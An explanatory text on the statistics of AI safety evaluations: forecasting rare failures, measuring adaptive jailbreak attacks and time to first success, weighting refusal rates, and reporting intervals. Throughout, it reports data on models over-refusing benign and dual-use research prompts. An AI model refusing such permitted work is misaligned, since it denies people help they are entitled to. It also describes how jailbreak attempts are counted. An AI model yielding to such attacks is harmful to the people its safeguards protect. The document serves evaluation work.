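A developer may worry less about 1,000 attempts at one prompt than about millions of different prompts. If the i-th of n queries produces a failure with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the aggregate risk. It also defines the worst-query risk, which is the largest pᵢ among the n queries, and the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries with pᵢ above a chosen threshold. A model can have a high aggregate risk even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. For example, if each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the aggregate risk is 63%.

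The forecasts use only the ten largest probabilities in the test. The method transforms each probability p to −ln(−ln p), plots it against the logarithm of the share of queries with a probability at least that large, and extends a straight line through the points to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

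The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution. But the forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so those outside the factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

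Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified output, which software can calculate without sampling thousands of answers. That probability is only a proxy for the probability of harmful answers in general. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment, and because the line is fitted to ten data points, it is sensitive to which queries the test includes.

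### Attacks that adapt

Everything so far assumes that attempts on an item are independent and equally likely to succeed. An adaptive attacker, who uses each refusal to choose the next attempt, breaks this assumption. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks, and Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't adapt.

For an adaptive attack, let hⱼ be the chance that attempt j succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. The k-attempt rate for one item is then

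1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

If an attacker's chances of success on four successive attempts are 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one success is 33%. Assuming a 2% chance on every attempt would give 8%. Dependence between attempts can also make further attempts useless, as when a provider returns a stored answer to a repeated request.

*ADVERSA* (2026) ran 15 adaptive conversations of up to ten rounds. Of the four successes it describes, three came in round 1 and one in round 2. If every round of every conversation had the same small chance of success, all four would come this early only about 0.3% of the time. This timing could mean that the rounds depend on each other, but it could also arise because some requests are easy to break and others nearly impossible.

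The estimator based on C(n, k) doesn't work for adaptive attacks, because it treats the order of the attempts as irrelevant. The evaluator should instead treat each complete run of the attack as one observation, start several fresh runs on each item, and calculate the share of runs that succeed by attempt k.

Many attacks stop at the first success, which can distort the estimated success rate per attempt even if the attempts are independent. Suppose every prompt has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the attacker makes up to ten attempts. Dividing successes by attempts for each prompt and then averaging gives about 24%, because a prompt that succeeds on the first attempt counts as 100%. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 10%, but if success rates differ between prompts, this method gives too much weight to the prompts that receive the most attempts.

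If an attack stops when a judge signals success, that judge affects which answers are generated, as well as scoring them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that a second judge applied later will then assess answers the first helped to select. The chance of at least one false positive also grows with the number of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers.

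### Time to first success

When an attack stops at its first success, the number of attempts it took is often a better summary than the success rate at one arbitrary k. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death or relapse. The survival function is the probability that no jailbreak has succeeded by attempt s, and the discovery function is 1 minus that. A plot of the discovery function shows the k-attempt success rate for every k up to the limit, and attempts on the same item don't have to be independent.

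The plot is especially useful when two attacks reach the same final success rate at different speeds. Suppose each attack gets up to ten attempts at each of ten prompts.

| Attack | Result | Rate after 10 attempts | Average attempts, successes only | Average attempts, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breaks 8 prompts on attempt 1 | 80% | 1 | 2.8 |
| B | Breaks 8 prompts on attempt 9 | 80% | 9 | 9.2 |
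| C | Breaks 1 prompt on attempt 1 | 10% | 1 | 9.1 |

The last column is a restricted mean, which counts each unbroken prompt as ten attempts, the limit. Averaging only the successes would make attack C look as efficient as attack A. *Helpful to a Fault* defines a similar restricted mean for discovering jailbreaks. In its tests, "time" is a position in a sequence of strategies, so the result also depends on the order in which the evaluator tries them.

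If some prompts got fewer attempts than others, for example because the budget ran out, the Kaplan-Meier method can still estimate the survival function. At each attempt number, it uses only the prompts that are still unbroken and still being tested. This works if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close a prompt was to breaking.

A k-attempt rate remains the better summary when k has a practical meaning, for example when a provider suspends accounts after 20 attempts. For a developer choosing such a limit, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) offers a more direct method, which puts a lower bound on the number of answers a model gives before its first unsafe one.

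## Reporting refusal and jailbreak rates across models and prompts

A published refusal rate usually combines several kinds of prompt, and the evaluator has to decide how much each kind counts. If r₁ to r_G are a model's refusal rates in G categories and the weights w₁ to w_G add up to 1, the overall rate is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_G r_G

and, if the categories are independent, its standard error is

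√(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + w_G²SE_G²).

Weighting by prompt weights each category by its share of the test prompts. Weighting by category gives every category the same weight, and weighting by expected use weights each category by its expected share of user requests.

The choice can create or remove a difference between two models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four public prompt sets. The table gives refusal rates on benign prompts for two Meta models. The prompt counts are estimates from the widths of the published intervals.

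| Prompt set | Benign prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | about 120,000 | 6.6% | 17.1% |
| OR-Bench | about 80,000 | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| BOLD | about 7,200 | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| XSTest | about 250 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Average, weighted by prompt | | 8% | 14% |
| Average, weighted by set | | 9% | 9% |

Weighting each prompt equally makes the combined result mostly a ToxiGen score. Weighting each dataset equally avoids that but gives XSTest's 250 prompts as much influence as ToxiGen's 120,000, which widens the 95% interval for Llama 3 8B from about ±0.15 points to ±0.6.

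Weighting prompt types by expected use can reverse a ranking. RefusalBench has equal numbers of benign, borderline and dual-use prompts, but a research assistant would probably receive mostly benign ones. The last column below assumes 90% benign, 8% borderline and 2% dual-use requests.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Equal weights | Assumed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 74.6% | 38.4% |
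| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 58.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 8.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses more than GPT-5.5 when all request categories have equal weight, but much less when they are weighted by assumed use. Few outsiders know the real mix of requests, so an evaluator who weights by use should publish the rate for each category and let readers apply their own weights.

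An average over ordinary use can be the wrong summary for jailbreaks, because an attacker may choose the category where the model is weakest. Airavata 7B, an Indian model in the same audit, gave harmful output on 4.2% of ToxiGen's toxic prompts overall but on 9.0% of those about mental disability. The rate for the worst category also belongs in the report. It needs an interval because the highest of many noisy rates tends to be an overestimate.

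### Unequal prompt mixes

Unequal mixes of prompts can make two identical models look different, as an earlier example showed, and can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 95% of easy harmful prompts and 60% of hard ones, while model B refuses 97% and 65%. Model B is better on both kinds, but A's test had 900 easy and 100 hard prompts, while B's had 100 easy and 900 hard. Overall, A refuses 91.5% of its prompts and B refuses 68.2%, so A looks better.

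| | Easy | Hard | Pooled | Standardised, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 97% | 65% | 68.2% | 81.0% |

Model A leads by 23.3 points in the pooled rates, which is more than 13 standard errors, so a significance test would strongly support the wrong conclusion. Using the same weights for both models, known as standardisation, again corrects this. Model B then leads by 3.5 points with equal weights, and by between 2 and 5 points with any other set of weights applied to both models.

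Standardisation removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise when a model has answered few prompts in a category. A answered only 100 hard prompts, so the 95% interval for the standardised difference runs from −1.9 to 8.9 points. If one model had answered no hard prompts, the analyst could compare the models only on easy ones. The categories also have to capture what makes a prompt difficult. If A's "hard" prompts were milder than B's, the standardised comparison would still favour A. Giving both models the same prompts avoids these problems, so standardisation is mainly useful for results that already exist.

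Al Hasan and Biswas use standardisation to compare demographic groups. A model may seem to refuse prompts about one group unusually often because a larger share of the test prompts about that group are toxic. They therefore calculate what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same share of toxic prompts. The adjustment changed refusal rates by up to 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 for Teuken 7B, a European model.

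### Harmful and benign prompts together

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts. Reports should therefore give refusal rates on both harmful and benign prompts, measured on the same version of the model with the same settings.

The OR-Bench results show that a model's refusal rate can tell us little about its harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that produce unsafe output.

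| Model | Benign prompts refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas report a correlation of −0.03 between the two rates and call them effectively unrelated. That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on one model, Airavata, which did badly on both. The OR-Bench figures for the 22 models in the paper's full results table give a correlation of −0.02, which changes to −0.38 when Airavata is left out. So models that refuse more benign prompts may well have a moderate tendency to comply with fewer harmful ones. Both rates are worth reporting even if they are correlated, since Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek R1 7B refuse almost equally few benign prompts but differ enormously in how many harmful ones they comply with.

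The harmful compliance rate is also less certain than the benign refusal rate. The audit used two judge models, and their results across the tested models had a correlation of 0.99 for benign refusals but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

### Youden's J

Youden's J, used earlier to describe a judge, can also combine a model's two refusal rates:

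J = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

The measure is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no benign ones, 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, and negative for a model that refuses benign prompts more often. Weidener and colleagues use RefusalBench's dual-use tier as the harmful prompts.

| Model | Refusal rate, all prompts | Rank by refusal rate | J |
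|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 1 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 2 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 3 (tied) | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 7 | 0.787 |

Grok has the highest J of all 19 models but ranks seventh by refusal rate. Kimi refuses almost everything, so it ranks first by refusal rate but has a J near zero. J fell by about 65% from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 because the newer version refused far more benign prompts and could not refuse more dual-use prompts, since the older version already refused all of them.

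J depends heavily on which prompts are treated as harmful. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a model scores higher on this J when it refuses a scientist with a good reason to ask. The paper also reports a second J that uses the 15 control prompts instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.132 to 0.922 with this change, and GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.379 to 0.064. A developer who wants models to help with dual-use research would prefer the second version, although it is based on far fewer prompts.

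#### The interval for J

The paper's formula for the variance of J adds the variances of the two refusal rates because it says the dual-use and benign prompts come from "disjoint" bundles. But each bundle is a matched triple with one prompt from each tier, so the two rates aren't independent. If a model tends to refuse both the dual-use and benign prompts in a triple or neither, ignoring this correlation makes the interval too wide, as in an unpaired comparison of two models.

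A second error works in the other direction and is usually larger. The variances come from Wilson intervals that treat the roughly 235 answers per tier as independent, although they come from only 47 prompts. The results table doesn't give intervals for J, but the published rates are enough to calculate them. The last two rows assume the worst case, in which a model's five answers to a prompt always agree.

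| Calculation | Grok 4.20 (J = 0.787) | GPT-5.5 (J = 0.298) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's formula, 235 answers per tier | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| 47 prompts per tier, tiers independent | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| 47 triples, strongest possible positive link | 0.67 to 0.90 | 0.17 to 0.43 |

Pairing hardly changes Grok's interval because Grok refuses few benign prompts. It can matter more for GPT-5.5, but the repeated answers still have a larger effect. Grok's J is 0.110 higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranks second. This lead is 2.7 standard errors by the paper's formula but only about 1.2 if each prompt counts once and the tiers and models are treated as independent, so Grok's first place is uncertain.

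A better method is to apply the item-difference formula described earlier to the 47 triples, using each triple's dual-use refusal rate minus its benign refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues already calculate these differences for another analysis.

#### What J hides

J gives a percentage point of missed harmful requests the same weight as a percentage point of refused benign ones. In use, the two can represent very different numbers of people. If a share π of requests is harmful, the expected cost per request is

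π × (cost of a miss) × (share of harmful requests answered) + (1 − π) × (cost of a needless refusal) × (share of benign requests refused).

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 resemble RefusalBench's dual-use prompts and the rest its benign ones. Grok would answer about 183 of the dual-use requests and refuse 30,000 benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would answer none of the dual-use requests and refuse about 323,000 benign ones. Sonnet therefore refuses about 1,600 more benign requests than Grok for each additional dual-use request it refuses. That trade-off would be absurd if the dual-use request were about a common laboratory protein, but it might be sensible if answering could lead to a pandemic. J doesn't account for this difference in harm and ranks Grok higher in both cases.

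J also ignores the borderline tier and treats a partial answer as no refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of dual-use prompts and partly complied with another 64%. It would have had the same low J if it had answered that 64% in full. J is a reasonable extra column in a results table, next to the rates used to calculate it.

### Blocked, failed and empty runs

Every rate also depends on which runs count in the denominator. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. It tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and harness (the software that runs the agent), three times per task. Of the 5,136 runs, 4,627 produced a scored verdict and the other 509 (10%) produced nothing usable.

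Their refusal rates use all attempts as the denominator and count runs without output as not blocked, while their pass rates leave out refused and failed runs. The paper states both rules, and both are defensible, but the resulting rates measure different things. Suppose that in 100 runs, the provider's filter blocks 40, the model refuses 5, 10 produce no output and 45 produce answers, of which 27 are correct.

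| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, empty runs count as not refused | 45/100 | 45% |
| Refusal, empty runs left out | 45/90 | 50% |
| Refusal, empty runs count as refused | 55/100 | 55% |
| Refusal by the model, among runs that reached it | 5/60 | 8% |
| Correct, among answers returned | 27/45 | 60% |
| Correct, among all runs | 27/100 | 27% |

The first and third rows give the lowest and highest refusal rates compatible with the missing data. If these two rates could lead to different conclusions, the evaluator needs to repeat the empty runs or find out why they failed.

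Leaving out blocked runs brings back the problem of unequal mixes. In one set of results, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks for GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4%. Its refusal rate among unblocked tasks is therefore about 7%, but that rate covers only tasks the filter classed as safe. Another provider's filter would block different tasks, so the two models' rates among unblocked tasks would be measured on different prompts.

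A judge model can also label an answer "empty" by mistake. In RefusalBench's side test of system prompts, one of the three judge models gave the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the answers it judged, although many of those answers were long technical texts. With no system prompt, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3% when non-responsive answers counted as refusals and 15.0% when they didn't. Weidener and colleagues noticed the fault and reported the lower figure.

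Nearly every combination in BioSecBench-Refusal refused routine tasks more often than red-team ones, which would make J negative. This doesn't prove that the filters are more sensitive to harmless content than to hazardous content, because the routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen", while the hazards in the red-team tasks are hidden in data files that a filter may never examine. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so refusing one isn't necessarily an error.

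Across the 16 combinations, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91. Combinations that refused more routine work also refused more hazardous requests, and this trade-off was much stronger than in the audit of open-weight models. But the combinations share models and provider filters, so they amount to far fewer than 16 independent observations.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both report the two kinds of error, which are harmful responses to harmful requests and refusals of benign ones. The summary of the Claude Opus 5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, covers both in one sentence. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refuses more. Without the over-refusal result, readers would think Sonnet 5 was simply better.

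OpenAI's evaluations hub scores answers on two measures, `not_unsafe` and `not_overrefuse`. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning better results on one kind of request without worse results on the other. Supporting such a claim statistically requires a significant improvement on one kind and a successful non-inferiority test on the other.

Both companies also test harder prompts separately from standard ones. The contents list of one Anthropic system card shows this for harmful and benign requests. Separate testing is good practice because passes on easy prompts could otherwise hide failures on hard ones.

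Headline figures often come without the details needed to interpret them. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence reporting these rates gives neither the number of prompts nor a confidence interval. With 200 independent prompts, the Wilson interval for Astra would run from 87% to 95%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 32.5-point gap, even with only 50 prompts per model. Readers have more reason to ask which attacks the tests used, how many attempts each attack got and how often Astra refuses legitimate security work.

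The number of prompts matters more when the difference between models is small. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and set the higher rate in bold. The failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. With separate sets of independent prompts, a difference of this size needs about 670 prompts per model to be significant at the 5% level. Bold type doesn't show whether the test was that large.

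Al Hasan and Biswas improve on most academic papers by giving a 95% interval for every rate, but they appear to use the textbook formula, which gives a zero-width interval when the observed rate is zero. On XSTest's harmful prompts, they report a harmful compliance rate of "0.00±0.00" for 11 of the 22 models. The other intervals imply about 200 prompts, so the upper limit for these 11 models should be about 1.8%. OpenAI warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

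### Confidence intervals or standard errors

When developers plot error bars, they often show one standard error on each side. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that this misleads readers because a range of ±1 standard error captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to read it as nearly certain. He recommends plotting 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide, and always labelling them.

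His examples mostly concern capability tests. Scale AI published averages with an unexplained "±", and Anthropic labelled some error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without saying whether they showed a standard error or an interval. Resampling only within problems keeps the problems fixed, so error bars made this way would describe the fixed-benchmark rate and be too narrow for new problems. The only report he had found with 95% intervals was METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

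BioSecBench-Refusal clearly labels its error bars as ±1 standard error, but they are still easy to misread. For a refusal rate of 30% on the 46 red-team tasks, with three runs of each, the bar would run from 26% to 34% if all 138 runs were independent. A 95% interval for new tasks could run from 17% to 43% if the three runs of each task always agreed. Readers can't tell from the label which assumption the bars use.

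When two bars of ±1 standard error just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 if the results are independent, so a visible gap between the bars is weak evidence of a difference. Checking whether 95% intervals overlap is a conservative test, as explained earlier. A separate plot of the differences with their own intervals is clearer than either type of error bar.

Arawjo also suggests making bars fade from the 95% limit towards the 99% and 99.9% limits, instead of giving them hard edges. He cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), in which people drew more accurate conclusions from gradients than from ordinary bar charts with error bars. Standard errors are still useful in tables, because readers can combine them in further calculations, but rates of rare failures need an interval as well.

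### What the international guidance asks for

Government evaluation institutes have agreed on some of this. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators on automated tests of language models. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.

The document recommends that evaluators report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, run several trials per item, and state how they combined the trials, for example into an average or a k-attempt rate. It also recommends checking automated judges against human labels, recording whether the model's safeguards were on, and keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge. For risk assessment, it mentions worst-case statistics as an alternative to averages.

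It also recommends tuning prompts on one part of the data and reporting results only on a separate part, typically 20% to 30% of the items. This also makes sense for jailbreaks, because an attack will look stronger than it is if it is scored on the prompts it was tuned on. Holding out that share of a 141-prompt test would leave only 28 to 42 prompts for the final result, so evaluators who plan to tune need to start with more.

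The guidance explicitly excludes refusal testing, other tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. Its only sentence on uncertainty doesn't mention clustering or specify which uncertainty the interval should describe. An evaluator could follow the guidance fully and still publish an interval of ±1 standard error from 705 answers to 141 prompts.

### An example report

This invented study compares two models, Alder and Birch. All intervals are 95% intervals, and the differences use unrounded rates.

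| Result | Alder | Birch | Alder minus Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 92.6% (88.1 to 97.2) | 86.2% (80.5 to 91.9) | 6.5 points (0.9 to 12.0) |
| Benign prompts refused | 11.6% (6.6 to 16.5) | 6.4% (2.2 to 10.5) | 5.2 points (0.4 to 10.0) |
| Youden's J | 0.81 (0.74 to 0.88) | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.87) | 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) |
| Harmful prompts broken within ten attack attempts | 22.0% (15.6 to 28.4) | 31.0% (23.8 to 38.2) | −9.0 points (−15.8 to −2.2) |

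The text beside the table could read:

> We estimated how often each model, as its developer's API served it in June 2026, refuses new prompts of the kinds we tested. The test had 300 harmful prompts from 60 templates and 300 benign prompts from another 60, with equal weight on three subject areas. Each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 1 with no system prompt. Alder's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 6.5 percentage points higher than Birch's (95% interval 0.9 to 12.0). We had chosen this as our main comparison before the test. On benign prompts, Alder's rate was 5.2 points higher (0.4 to 10.0). We paired the models' results by prompt and clustered the standard errors by template. A judge model labelled all the answers, and two people checked 800 random answers from each model, about half of them refusals. The judge recognised 97% of Alder's refusals and 96% of Birch's,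 and mislabelled 2% of each model's other answers as refusals. The refusal rates and their intervals allow for these errors. Before correction, Alder refused 90.0% of harmful prompts and 13.0% of benign ones, and Birch refused 83.0% and 8.0%. In a separate test, we tried one fixed jailbreak method ten times on each harmful prompt, and people confirmed every success. No provider filter blocked a request. We left out 12 requests to Alder and 9 to Birch that timed out, which could change any refusal rate by at most 0.8 points.

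Alder and Birch have almost the same J, although Alder refuses more prompts of both kinds. Someone choosing between them has to decide which kind of error matters more.

The most useful thing to release with such a report is the item-level data, with one row per trial. From those rows, other people can apply different weights, pair the models, cluster by template and compare the results with a model released later. A table of averages allows none of this. A full release would contain:

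- for every trial, the model version, prompt ID, template, category, trial or attempt number, and outcome (answered, refused, blocked, timed out or empty)
- the judge's label for every answer, and the human label where one exists
- the prompts and answers, or only IDs and hashes where the text is dangerous
- the system prompt, sampling settings, provider, dates and state of the safeguards
- the judge's model version and instructions
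- the analysis code and the dated plan

Researchers can publish outcomes even when the prompts are too dangerous to release. Weidener and colleagues kept the text of their 15 control prompts private but published an ID and a hash for each, along with each model's refusal results. The hash is a digital fingerprint that lets an approved researcher confirm that a private copy of a prompt matches the one the models received. Wintermute and colleagues made only two of their 107 tasks public and restrict access to the full set. They could use IDs and hashes in the same way to publish an outcome for every run.
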